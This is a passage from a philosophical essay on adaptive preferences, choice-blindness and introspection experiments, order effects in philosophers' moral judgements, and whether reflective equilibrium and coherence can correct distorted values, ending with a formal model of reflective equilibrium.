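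The likelihood ratio measures how strongly her choice supports the claim that she prefers a polygamous marriage to a monogamous one. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that she does or doesn't. Her only alternative is to stay single, so she would probably accept the proposal either way, say with a probability of 0.95 if she prefers polygamy and 0.90 if she doesn't. Her acceptance then raises the observer's probability that she prefers polygamy from 50 per cent to only about 51. If a monogamous marriage were also available and no harder for her to choose, and the probabilities of her choosing polygamy were 0.9 and 0.2, the same choice would raise it to about 82 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a choice can be poor evidence of a person's preferences even when those preferences have not adapted, because the option she wanted may not have been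 available.

Enoch concludes that a person who picks the best of several bad options consents to that option over the others, but not to having only bad options. Taking her best option away without improving the rest would make things worse for her, and her acceptance of it doesn't excuse whoever limited her options.

People can also adapt emotionally to a condition they would still prefer not to have. Enoch cites the philosopher Peter Railton on people who have had a colostomy, an operation that diverts waste through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. Patients with a permanent colostomy are happier than they had expected to be, and happier than patients whose colostomy is temporary, but they would still rather live without one. An observer who measured only their happiness might wrongly conclude that they no longer cared.

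The case is harder when a woman would refuse the better option even if it were open to her. Enoch describes a young woman, perhaps in South Asia, who grows up where wives commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She thinks this is right and would rather her husband have too much than have enough herself. Sen made a similar example famous, and the development theorist Bina Agarwal has since questioned it. A wife who eats little may fear what would happen if she took more. But if Enoch's woman would still eat too little with nothing to fear, his distinctions do not explain her preference away.

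### The wrong kind of reason

Enoch thinks that adaptation is often irrational in one respect, even when it is sensible overall. People normally have reason to want something because of what it is like. Derek Parfit called such reasons object-given. People can also have state-given reasons, which come from the benefits of wanting the thing. If someone offered you a fortune to believe that the number of stars is even, you would have a reason to acquire the belief but no evidence that it is true. A similar offer could give you a reason to want a saucer of mud, even though the mud itself would be no better.

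An adaptive preference is often a response to the benefits of having that preference. The teenager who persuades herself that philosophy is better than music, because it hurts to keep wanting to compose, has learned nothing new about either. Convincing herself may still be a good idea. Enoch suggests that for some people living under oppression, adapting in this way is an important means of survival, and he doesn't think they deserve blame for it. He acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether state-given reasons are always of the wrong kind.

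The distinction explains why a preference like the teenager's is almost no evidence of which career is better. She would have come to prefer philosophy however good a composer's life is, because she was moved by the pain of wanting that life. Her preference is still good evidence of what she now wants. On Enoch's view it may also be entirely her own, since responding to the wrong kind of reason doesn't by itself make a preference less autonomous.

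### Injustice and the piano

Enoch thinks the hungry woman's preference is less than fully autonomous, and he looks for what distinguishes her from the fox. Structural accounts of autonomy don't help, because she may endorse her preference without reservation. He also denies that the problem is the content of her preference. A woman might go hungry for her husband out of love in a place where nobody expected her to, and that could be her own choice. And if someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preferences with good ones, that would not make the good ones autonomous.

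Enoch proposes that a preference is less autonomous if injustice towards the person helped to shape it in the appropriate way. All preferences have outside causes, but the hungry woman's came from a social order that routinely violates her rights, whereas nobody had wronged the fox. The more serious the injustice, and the larger its part compared with other causes, the less autonomous the preference is. The woman may still be able to make the preference her own later, perhaps by understanding how it arose and endorsing it anyway. Enoch credits the philosopher Rosa Terlazzo with an earlier theory of this general type, which considers how valuable a person's options were when the preference formed.

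The words "in the appropriate way" are there because of cases like this one. Suppose someone kidnaps Enoch and holds him for years in a room with little but a piano. He comes to love playing it, and still does after his release. The kidnapping was a serious injustice and caused the preference, yet the preference seems to be his own. Enoch answers that the preference has to be sensitive to the injustice of the circumstances, whereas here the injustice is incidental. He admits that this isn't fully clear, and relies partly on people's ability to recognise an odd causal chain.

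The requirement is hard to reconcile with what Enoch says about a variation on the fable. If Aesop stole grapes that the fox was entitled to, and the fox then stopped wanting them, Enoch would count the fox's new preference as non-autonomous. But the fox is reacting to the grapes being out of reach, and would have reacted the same way if a storm had blown them away. His preference seems no more sensitive to injustice than the pianist's. It might be better to ask what the injustice took from the person. Aesop took the thing that the fox then stopped wanting, while the kidnapper took nearly everything except the piano. If Enoch had come to prefer the locked room to the world outside, his preference would look much more like the fox's.

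However it is worded, this kind of defect, like Beth's, needn't make a preference poor evidence of what someone now wants, but it does affect how much weight others should give to that want. Suppose a musician gives up music because somebody lied to her about her talent, and then lets you take her instruments. Enoch thinks her permission may not have its full force. More generally, he argues that when injustice has shaped a choice, one of the usual reasons for not interfering with it becomes weaker or disappears. He calls this conclusion dangerous and adds that it isn't a reason to interfere, that interventions often do harm, and that outsiders will seldom know enough about how a preference arose.

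### Does it matter that a preference has adapted?

Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many of the preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates these from the bad ones by asking whether the person endorses them on reflection. This seems right about the schoolteacher. If she looks back and is glad that she didn't spend thirty years paying for a house, it hardly matters that she started to feel this way because she couldn't afford one. Enoch objects that Bruckner doesn't make clear what each preference is over, so some of the preferences he defends may never have adapted. Reflective endorsement is also least reassuring in the most worrying cases, such as that of the hungry woman, who may endorse her preference on the basis of ideas about wives and husbands that she absorbed along with it.

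Dale Dorsey, another philosopher, argues that if the usual examples are troubling, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. He takes no position on whether the examples are troubling. Comparing the hungry woman with someone who eats too little because of a foolish diet book gives his argument some support, since both are malnourished and it would be strange to worry about only one. An observer who knows that a preference is adaptive can infer that it would probably have formed whatever the merits of the options. But the same is true of a preference that comes from endless repetition or from copying the neighbours, so Dorsey seems right that adaptation isn't special.

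The philosopher Serene Khader counts a preference as adaptive if it is incompatible with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change under better conditions or with more information. The schoolteacher's contentment with two rooms doesn't qualify, because people can flourish in two rooms, but a preference for going hungry probably does. Khader's account is perfectionist, meaning it relies on a view about what is good for people whether or not they agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that someone with adaptive preferences can still be autonomous and an agent.

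Khader's requirement that the preference would change in better conditions is the most useful one for an observer, because it is a prediction that events could prove wrong. Terlazzo's standard is stricter: a preference escapes suspicion only if it has already survived reflection in the presence of valuable alternatives. Because nobody has ever given the hungry woman those alternatives, she might pass Khader's test without anyone knowing it, and through no fault of her own she can't yet pass Terlazzo's.

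### The objection from disrespect

All of these theories allow an outsider to decide not to take a woman's preference at face value. *Erreur de diagnostic* ("Misdiagnosis"; Lemay 2020) points out that the outsiders have mostly been academics at Western universities and the women mostly poor and from the global South. The debate grew up around development agencies, which have to decide what to fund or discourage. Lemay quotes the philosopher Uma Narayan's complaint that Western feminists "overemphasize constraints and underemphasize choice in Other cultural contexts" and do the reverse at home. A Western woman who risks her health for cosmetic surgery may also be adapting to an oppressive standard, but development programmes aren't aimed at women like her.

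Narayan's example is a community of Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public. They know that this limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on men. They also value the modesty and propriety that the veil signifies, and the superior standing it gives them among other Muslim women. Narayan objects to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". For her, a choice is autonomous if the person making it is a normal adult who has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and is not being literally coerced. Her standard suits a government deciding whether to overrule somebody. It is less helpful to a listener who wants to know what the women value, because an adult who meets it may still be choosing the least bad of several poor options. In this case the women have largely answered that question themselves by listing both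 the drawbacks and the benefits.

The anthropologists Saba Mahmood and Lila Abu-Lughod press the objection further. Mahmood, who studied women in the Islamic revival, rejects the usual definition of agency as reflecting on one's own values and acting accordingly. If she is right, an observer who looks for independent reflection and finds obedience may be missing the kind of agency the woman has. Lemay reads both anthropologists as threatening the universal standards that Nussbaum and Khader depend on, because both associate such standards with the old imperial wish to save women from their own cultures. Lemay still thinks a weak universalism can survive their criticism. That seems reasonable, since hunger harms people in every culture, even though the meaning of a veil depends on who is wearing it and where.

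Enoch replies that it isn't an insult to say that a preference lacks autonomy. The fault lies with the woman's situation and the people who put her in it, and she may still be a fully responsible agent. He also distinguishes sovereignty, which is having the last word over one's own life, from living by commitments that are truly one's own. The Mormon wife can have the last word even if injustice shaped her preference, and ignoring what she says would violate her sovereignty.

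This deals with the insult better than with the silencing. A woman might not mind hearing that her society has wronged her, but she would mind if nothing she said could count against the diagnosis. Her protests would be taken as a sign of oppression, and her contentment as a sign of deeper oppression. Crisp's treatment of contented consumers had the same fault. Disabled people face this problem too, since they often say that their lives go well and others attribute this to adaptation. The bioethicist Sara Goering recommends starting from a presumption that they are right. An observer who does that can still change his mind, but he needs some reason other than that he would hate to live as they do.

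### Opening the option

Suppose a health worker visits the hungry woman's village. He can infer from her habits that she prefers eating little to whatever she thinks would happen if she ate more. If she tells him calmly and in private that a wife ought to eat less, he has fairly good evidence that she believes it. But he can't tell from her habits or her statement whether she is well, which he can check by weighing her, or what she would want if she had grown up where women ate as much as men.

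He can learn more by asking narrower questions, such as whether she would eat more if there were plenty for everyone, or whether she would want her daughter to go hungry too. Some questions are harmless, but Enoch warns that finding out exactly why a person has a preference may require more intrusion than anyone could justify.

The worker could also try changing her options, for example by opening a canteen where women can eat at midday at no cost to their families. If she eats well there, she probably never preferred going hungry for its own sake, and only wanted to avoid a quarrel or leave enough for her husband. If she carries the food home to him, she may be afraid of him, love him, or believe that he deserves it more than she does, and the worker will have to ask her which.

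## How reliable is a person's endorsement of their own judgements?

The health worker's last resort is to ask the woman why she carries the food home. Theories of autonomy often depend on the person's own view too. Frankfurt asks whether she identifies with her desire, and Christman asks how she would feel about it if she understood where it came from. Both rely on reflective endorsement, which is a person's approval, on reflection, of one of her own desires, values or judgements. Psychologists have tested how steady this approval is, mostly by interfering with it.

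### Swapped photographs and reversed answers

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times per participant, the experimenter used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected photograph. Participants spoke up about only 13 per cent of these swaps, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). In most of the other cases, they explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

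Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, because few people care much which of two strangers is prettier. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The rest rated current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had given an 8 to a ban on surveillance now appeared to have given an 8 to allowing it. The experimenter then asked participants to read out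 three of their answers, two of them reversed, and explain each one.

Participants noticed about half of the reversed answers, either correcting them on the spot or saying afterwards that something had felt wrong. Three raters, who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, judged that 53 per cent of participants had argued unequivocally against their own original view at least once. People with more extreme ratings noticed more often, but even when the original rating was a 1 or a 9, nearly a third of the reversals went unnoticed. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

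The most quoted figure from this experiment, that 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal, can make detection seem rarer than it was. Each participant faced two reversals, so most could miss at least one even if half of all reversals were detected. Similarly, participants in *Self-delivered misinformation* corrected 61 per cent of altered answers, but 72 per cent of participants missed at least one of three.

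Even so, the explanations cast doubt on treating good reasons as a sign of a settled view. The raters could infer a participant's position from her explanation about as well when the position was false as when it was real. If Ines gave an interviewer three fluent reasons for admiring visible wealth, he would learn that she can defend the idea, but much less about whether she held it before he asked.

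### Noticing without saying so

Participants in these experiments may have noticed the change and kept quiet. Grassi and colleagues tested this with 64 people in two computerised experiments. Participants chose between two pictures thirty times. On eight occasions, the computer then displayed the rejected picture for five seconds, and participants had to explain why they had chosen it. The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. At the end, they revealed the trick and asked participants to identify the swapped pairs.

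With colour photographs, participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps during the experiment. Afterwards they correctly identified 83 per cent of those they had not reported. Of the ten people who had reported none, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had just given reasons for the wrong picture. With black-and-white faces, which are closer to the 2005 materials, participants identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not reported. In both experiments their pupils widened at the swaps, whether or not they reported them.

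The first of these results is strong evidence that failing to report a swap is a poor measure of failing to notice it, at least when the pictures are memorable. The result with faces is harder to interpret. It might mean that people missed most of those swaps, but participants also failed to pick out nearly half of the swaps they had complained about at the time, so many of them had probably forgotten. The widening of participants' pupils doesn't settle the matter, because another research team saw the same effect and attributed it to mental effort without awareness. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* describes earlier work as showing that many people miss the changes even when researchers allow for attention and social pressure, but according to Grassi and colleagues, the earlier checks for whether people noticed without saying so were indirect.

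Grassi and colleagues also accept that their findings may not fully apply to experiments with conjuring tricks. A participant who sees her own pen mark beside a statement has strong evidence that she agreed with it, and may reasonably conclude that she misread the question. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) fits this explanation. Participants corrected only 12 per cent of altered answers when the researchers used a trick with a paper survey, but 41 per cent in a second, computer-based experiment without a trick, perhaps because people know that computers can go wrong. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

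Which explanation is right matters to anyone trying to learn what a person values. If the person has noticed the mistake and is being polite, she still knows her own view, and asking her privately or in a less awkward setting should bring it out. Ines misreported her view in the same way at the developer's lunch. If the person has lost track of her answer, asking more tactfully won't help. In both cases, her saying "yes, that's what I think" is weak evidence that she thought it beforehand.

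### Attitudes a week later

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether misleading people about their own answers had lasting effects on their political attitudes. Polite agreement, by contrast, ought to wear off once the experimenter has gone. Participants at Lund University in Sweden used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as returning control of schools from local councils to the state. The tablet then displayed four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to confirm where they stood, while the other half also had to explain why. Everyone could press a button to change an answer. They rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. The researchers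 ran the experiment with 140 people and repeated it with 232.

Participants corrected about half of the altered answers in both experiments. The table gives the share of later answers on the opposite side of the scale from the participant's original answer.

| What happened to the original answer | 140 people, same day | 140 people, a week later | 232 people, same day | 232 people, a week later |
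|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tablet moved it and the participant let it pass | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| The tablet moved it and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| The tablet left it alone | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

Politeness alone can't easily explain the top row, because nobody had to agree with a false answer a week later. Grassi and colleagues suspect that people who felt unsure changed their minds when they saw the altered answer, and later forgot what they had originally said. That may well be true, but their political opinions would still have changed because a fault in a tablet altered their answers.

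The top row exaggerates the effect of the alteration. The tablet altered answers at random, but participants chose which ones to correct, and they tended to correct the views they held strongly and confidently. The answers they left uncorrected therefore included more weakly held opinions, which cross the middle of a scale more easily anyway. A fairer comparison is between all the altered answers, corrected or not, and all the unaltered ones. By that measure, altering an answer moved people's views by about 12 or 13 points on a 100-point scale on the same day. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. That is still a surprisingly large effect for a momentary change that came with no argument.

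People who had to explain their answers corrected somewhat more of the altered ones, about 55 per cent compared with 45 per cent for people who only had to confirm theirs. But when they let an altered answer pass, their views moved about 10 points further than the views of people who had only confirmed it. They may have talked themselves into the new opinion, but the people who still hadn't noticed after explaining themselves may also have had weaker opinions to begin with. The researchers found no clear effect of explaining when they counted all the altered answers together. In the larger experiment, they also timed the explanations. Among people who let an altered answer pass, they found no clear sign that those who talked for longer moved further. But among people who corrected one, those who had spent longer on it shifted somewhat more towards the altered answer, even though they had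 rejected it.

These experiments also give good evidence that people's judgements are stable. When the tablet didn't change an answer, participants were on the same side of the issue a week later more than 80 per cent of the time. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study in which people's party loyalties barely changed over almost four decades. A Swedish student's view on who should run the schools probably isn't central to her life, so the experiment doesn't show that she could lose her love of her family or her hatred of cruelty in the same way. Even the small shifts in preference found with photographs may fade. Strandberg and colleagues report that Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found that swapped faces changed people's preferences in the short term but not a week later.

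People also catch more changes when they know the subject well. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85 per cent of the swaps, and another in which people caught almost every change to their answers about their own past misconduct. But personal relevance is not always enough. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents immediately noticed 11 per cent of changes to choices that were highly relevant to them and 10 per cent of changes to choices that weren't. Nobody has switched a conviction that a person has organised her life around, and it is hard to see how anyone could. If an experimenter handed Ines a form that appeared to show she had written that wealth has nothing to do with success, she would almost certainly object.

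### Explaining a choice of poster

A person's own explanations can change what she prefers, even when nobody deceives her. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) asked 43 women at the University of Virginia to rate five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Before rating them, half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their choice of degree. The experimenter then told each woman she could take a poster home, and left the room while she chose.

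Of the women who had written about their degrees, 95 per cent chose a painting, compared with 64 per cent of those who had given reasons for their opinions of the posters. About three and a half weeks later, a different researcher telephoned to ask whether they still had the poster and had hung it up, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

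Wilson and colleagues think that people often can't tell why they like something, so they list whatever is easy to put into words. It is easier to say what is funny about a cat on a rope than what is beautiful about water lilies. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and their ratings closely followed the reasons they had written. At home they stopped analysing the poster and went back to seeing it as they normally would. Wilson and Schooler had found something similar in *Thinking too much* (1991), where students who analysed why they liked various strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who just rated them. The poster study improved on this by measuring people's own later satisfaction, since there is nothing wrong with disagreeing with an expert about jam.

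The study is small, and one result doesn't fit the explanation very well. If the women were unhappy because analysing had led them to the wrong poster, those who analysed and still chose a painting should have been as happy as those who chose one without analysing. They were somewhat less happy. The difference might be due to chance, since there were only 14 women in one group and 19 in the other, but analysing pictures might also make people enjoy their choice less, whichever one they pick. Only six women who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster answered the telephone survey, far too few to decide between these possibilities.

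The effect also seems to depend on what people know. It was strongest among women who had taken few art courses, although the evidence for this is weak too because there were so few participants. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject tend to have consistently favourable or unfavourable beliefs about it, so whichever reasons come to mind will support what they already felt. They don't recommend giving up introspection. Attending to a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't seem to have the same effect, and they note that examining one's reasons could be a good way to weaken a racial prejudice.

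That last example makes the results harder to apply to values. Wilson and colleagues trust a woman's ordinary reaction to a poster, which is reasonable because she has to live with the poster, but her ordinary reaction to a neighbour of another race may not deserve the same trust. If Ines began to doubt her view of wealth while trying to explain it, she might be losing touch with what she values, as the women apparently did, or she might be discovering that she had never had a good reason for it. The change would look the same in either case, so it would help to know whether the doubt lasted and whether she was glad of it a month later.

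### Philosophers and the order of cases

Moral philosophers might do better than other people because they spend their careers examining judgements about difficult cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, comparing 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 other academics.

All participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the switch case, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack where it will kill one person. In the push case, someone pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. Some participants saw a variant of the push case in which a lever drops the victim onto the track. The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each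 case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This half took about twice as long as the rest.

The order of the cases clearly affected people's ratings. Of those who saw the switch case first, 24 per cent gave the switch and push cases the same moral rating, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw the push case first. Order affected the philosophers about as much as the other academics. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who specialised in ethics, claimed expertise on these very cases, or said they already had a stable opinion about them. Being told to reflect made people more likely to distinguish between the cases, but it didn't reduce the influence of order.

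The effect of wording was larger. In one scenario, 800 people will die of a disease unless the authorities act. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everybody. Some participants instead read an equivalent description, that 600 people would die under the first programme. Among philosophers, 79 per cent preferred the gamble when the wording was about deaths, compared with 32 per cent when it was about people saved, so the wording must have determined the answer for nearly half of them.

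In their defence, the philosophers may have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme better than the version described in terms of deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people's answers to a second scenario moved towards the wording they had seen first, which wouldn't happen if they were just responding to what each sentence meant. The order effect can also be partly defended. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may judge the switch more harshly out of a desire to be consistent, which is not a failure of reasoning. But someone who starts with the switch is often just as reasonable and reaches a different judgement.

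Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that other studies have since confirmed the finding about philosophers for individual cases. In a related experiment, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral Intuitions*, found that philosophers were influenced about as much as other people by whether a moral question was about themselves or somebody else, but in the opposite direction.

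The evidence about general principles is much less clear. In 2012 Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases also affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. This finding failed to replicate in 2015, when 59 per cent accepted the doctrine after one order and 62 per cent after the other. The philosophers' views on a less familiar principle, about whether it is worse to harm someone face to face, did depend on which cases they had seen. Philosophers probably have firmer opinions about a doctrine they have taught for years than about a rating on a seven-point scale.

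A 15-second pause is also not a fair test of careful reflection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman admit that their results surprised them, and they still doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to make the trolley problem famous, would change her verdicts if the order of the cases were reversed. But they found no level of expertise at which the order effect got smaller, and a person who feels sure that her own view is stable apparently can't rely on that feeling.

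### Reflection and authority

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that reflective endorsement can turn an impulse into a reason to act, a more important role than reporting what a person thinks. *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) starts from the fact that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. Roughly, it does if the person could act on it as a general law and still be someone she values being, such as a good friend, a parent or a human being. Korsgaard thinks this approval gives the desire authority over the person, whereas for Frankfurt it makes the desire her own.

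Korsgaard could accept the results of every experiment in this section, because she is describing what people have to do when they deliberate. Someone deciding whether to report a friend to the police still has to think about it and decide, even after reading about choice blindness. Korsgaard could add that the people in the park were explaining a mark on a form, which isn't reflection in her sense.

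This is a good defence of reflection for the person deliberating, but it doesn't help an observer much. Suppose a participant thinks hard about surveillance after the experimenter has reversed her answer, and ends up sincerely supporting it. On Korsgaard's view, she may now have good reason to support it. But her endorsement is then partly a decision, so it is poor evidence of what she valued before the experiment. And if the order of two examples can affect which judgements survive her scrutiny, it can also affect which ones have authority over her. Korsgaard's test would exclude some possible results, but would probably leave more than one.

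The American philosopher Hilary Kornblith thinks people expect too much of reflection. In *On Reflection* (2012), he argues that someone who examines her beliefs has to rely on her other beliefs and habits of thought, which may be just as unreliable. If she has to check a belief before she can trust it, she has to check the check too, which leads to a regress like the one that troubled Frankfurt. Kornblith also draws on psychology to argue that people who examine their own thinking often construct a flattering story about it and become more confident without becoming more accurate.

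The experiments support part of this. People did construct stories, and explaining a false answer probably made them more likely to keep it, but it also seems to have helped some people notice that the answer was false. In the larger of the two Swedish political experiments, participants who did well on a short test of careful reasoning corrected more of the altered answers. So whether reflection helps depends on the person and the subject. Kornblith can accept this, since his main point is that reflection is one mental process among others and its reliability has to be shown in the same way.

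John Doris raises a different doubt in *Talking to Our Selves* (2015). He uses the term "defeater" for a cause of a person's behaviour that she would not recognise as a reason for it if she knew about it. A philosopher who learned that she had condemned the switch case only because it came second would presumably not regard the order as a reason to condemn it. If acting for oneself requires knowing why one acts, and people can seldom rule out defeaters, then they can seldom be confident that they are acting for themselves.

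Doris avoids this conclusion by dropping the requirement of accurate self-knowledge. He thinks that people act for themselves when their behaviour expresses their values, and that they work out those values largely by explaining themselves to one another. Explanations that are partly false can still help them do this. A man who says he gave money to a stranger because he is generous may be wrong about his motive, but he now has a standard to live up to, and his friends will remind him of it.

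This is a plausible account of how people form many of their commitments, but it also fits the Swedish experiments. Participants there explained attitudes that the experimenters had chosen for them, and some then kept those attitudes. If people's values grow out of conversations about what they have done, whoever controls those conversations can influence their values. An advertiser who keeps telling Ines what kind of person she is takes part in those conversations too. Doris's theory needs a way to distinguish a friend's contribution from the advertiser's, and people's own explanations can't provide one because they sound much the same in both cases.

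In *The Reflective Life* (2008), Valerie Tiberius argues that living well means living by values one can endorse on reflection, but she accepts that people are bad at knowing their own minds. She therefore recommends certain habits instead of constant self-examination. People should keep their problems in perspective, know themselves reasonably well, and be able to shift their attention, which includes knowing when to stop reflecting and get on with what they care about. Their endorsements can still be wrong, so they should be ready to revise them as they learn more.

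This view fits the evidence better than the others. Someone who knew about the poster study could look at the pictures and take home the one she liked. She could spell out her reasons only for choices where they are likely to matter, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city she dislikes. She might also think about that choice on several days, describing it to herself first as what she would gain and then as what she would lose. If her answer stayed the same, it would be better evidence of what she values than an answer reached in one long evening of thinking.

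But these precautions guard against influences that vary from one occasion to the next, such as the wording of a question or the reasons that come to mind. Ines has heard the same message about success from advertisements since she was nine. She could ask herself about success every week for a year, in different words each time, and still get the same answer because of those advertisements.

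## Which distortions can reflective equilibrium correct?

To reach reflective equilibrium, Ines would need an answer that fits her other judgements and her principles. In the wide version, she would also have to still hold that answer after comparing it with rival views. How much this corrects the advertisements' influence depends on how much of the rest of her outlook they shaped, as three versions of her story show.

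### One stray judgement

In the first version, the advertisements gave Ines only one conviction, that her cousin with the big house has succeeded in life. Her other judgements come from her parents, her work and her friends. She thinks her old schoolteacher succeeded and the nurse next door is succeeding. She thinks a neighbour who won the lottery hasn't achieved anything by it, and an uncle who grew rich by cheating his partners wasted his life.

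She tries the principle that a life succeeds to the extent that other people can see the person has prospered. This fits her judgement about the cousin but conflicts with the other four. The principle that a life succeeds if it leaves other people better off fits those four, but under it the cousin's house does not count towards his success. She could combine the two, so that either usefulness or visible wealth is enough, but then the lottery winner and the uncle would both count as successes. The smallest change is to give up her judgement about the cousin, or at least to suspend it until she knows what he has done for anybody.

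Ines has corrected the influence of the advertisements without knowing that they influenced her, and even a narrow equilibrium was enough. But a judgement that conflicts with the rest isn't always the mistaken one. A slave-owner's son with one uneasy feeling that slavery is wrong could discard it the same way. He would be more likely to keep it if he sought a wide equilibrium, because he would have to consider arguments that support it.

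### A false belief

In the second version, Ines thinks a successful life is a useful one, and she admires big houses because she believes people mostly get rich by providing what others need. Her principle and judgements already agree, so she doesn't have to change either to reach a narrow equilibrium. To reach a wide equilibrium, she also has to consider what economists and historians know about how people get big houses. If she learns her neighbours inherited most of the houses she admires, she can stop admiring the owners without changing her principle.

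This works only if Ines finds the facts. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, does not count a judgement as considered if it rests on a factual error. That is a sensible definition, but it doesn't help Ines discover the error, and until she does, her judgement will look considered to her.

### One source for everything

In the third version, the advertisements shaped nearly all of Ines's views about success. She thinks her cousin has succeeded, the teacher wasted her talents, the nurse deserves pity, the lottery winner is finally a success, and the uncle did well because he kept the house. She finds it obvious that people who claim not to care about money are consoling themselves.

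Her judgements fit the principle of visible prosperity perfectly. The rival principle of usefulness conflicts with all her judgements, and she already has an explanation of why people believe it. She asks whether wealth would matter if nobody could see it, decides it wouldn't, and concludes that she was right to emphasise visibility. She reads that repetition makes claims seem true and accepts this, but thinks the advertisers happened to be repeating a truth.

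An argument might still surprise her, so she may not end up with the judgements she started with. But if she does, she will probably be more confident in them, because she now has a theory and has answered the objections to it.

### When agreement is evidence

Her extra confidence would be justified if agreement among judgements always made them more likely to be true. Suppose that Ines makes five judgements in favour of some claim, and that each is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Each then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the judgements are independent, meaning that their errors have no common cause, the ratios multiply:

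2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

Starting from even odds, five independent judgements that each have a likelihood ratio of 2 raise the probability that a claim is true to about 97 per cent. If all five repeat one source, the last four add nothing to the first, so the combined ratio stays at 2 and the probability is about 67 per cent. If each judgement has a ratio of 1, even a hundred of them provide no evidence.

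Usually nobody can be certain whether the judgements share a source. Suppose that Ines makes each judgement with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that all five repeat one source. The combined likelihood ratio is then only about 4, and if the chance is 50 per cent it is about 2.2. Even a small chance of a common source matters this much because perfect agreement is itself some reason to suspect one. When the claim is false, five independent judgements would all support it about once in 400 times, but five copies would do so three times in ten.

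Philosophers have proved more general results about coherence, roughly the extent to which beliefs support one another. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, cite Erik Olsson's finding that coherence provides no justification unless there is independent reason to think the evidence is connected with the truth. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann compared sets of claims that were equally probable before independent, partly reliable sources reported them. They showed that even for such sets, ranking by coherence alone cannot always identify which set is more probable after the reports, because the answer can depend on how reliable the sources are.

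Kauppinen and Hirvelä conclude that coherence can at best amplify whatever credibility the judgements already have. The multiplication above works in the same way, and it can also count against a claim. If each judgement were twice as likely when the claim was false as when it was true, five independent judgements would together be 32 times as likely when it was false.

How strong the evidence is depends on the claim it is meant to support. In the third version, Ines's five judgements are hardly any evidence that wealth makes a life successful, but they are strong evidence that she now has an outlook centred on wealth. Although the outlook came from a single source, each judgement is a separate sign that she has it.

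### A formal model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a set of rules that a computer can follow. They represent a topic as a fixed stock of sentences with logical connections between them. A person's commitments, C, are the sentences she accepts, and her theory, T, is a consistent set of principles from the same stock. Her initial commitments are C₀. Each combination of commitments and theory gets a score:

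Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A × account(C, T) + α_S × systematicity(T) + α_F × faithfulness(C | C₀)

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match her commitments. Systematicity is high when a few principles have many implications. Faithfulness falls when she drops or denies commitments she started with, but not when she adds new ones. The three weights, written as α, cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

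The person starts from her initial commitments and any theory. She switches to the theory that scores best given her commitments, then to the commitments that score best given her new theory, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always stops.

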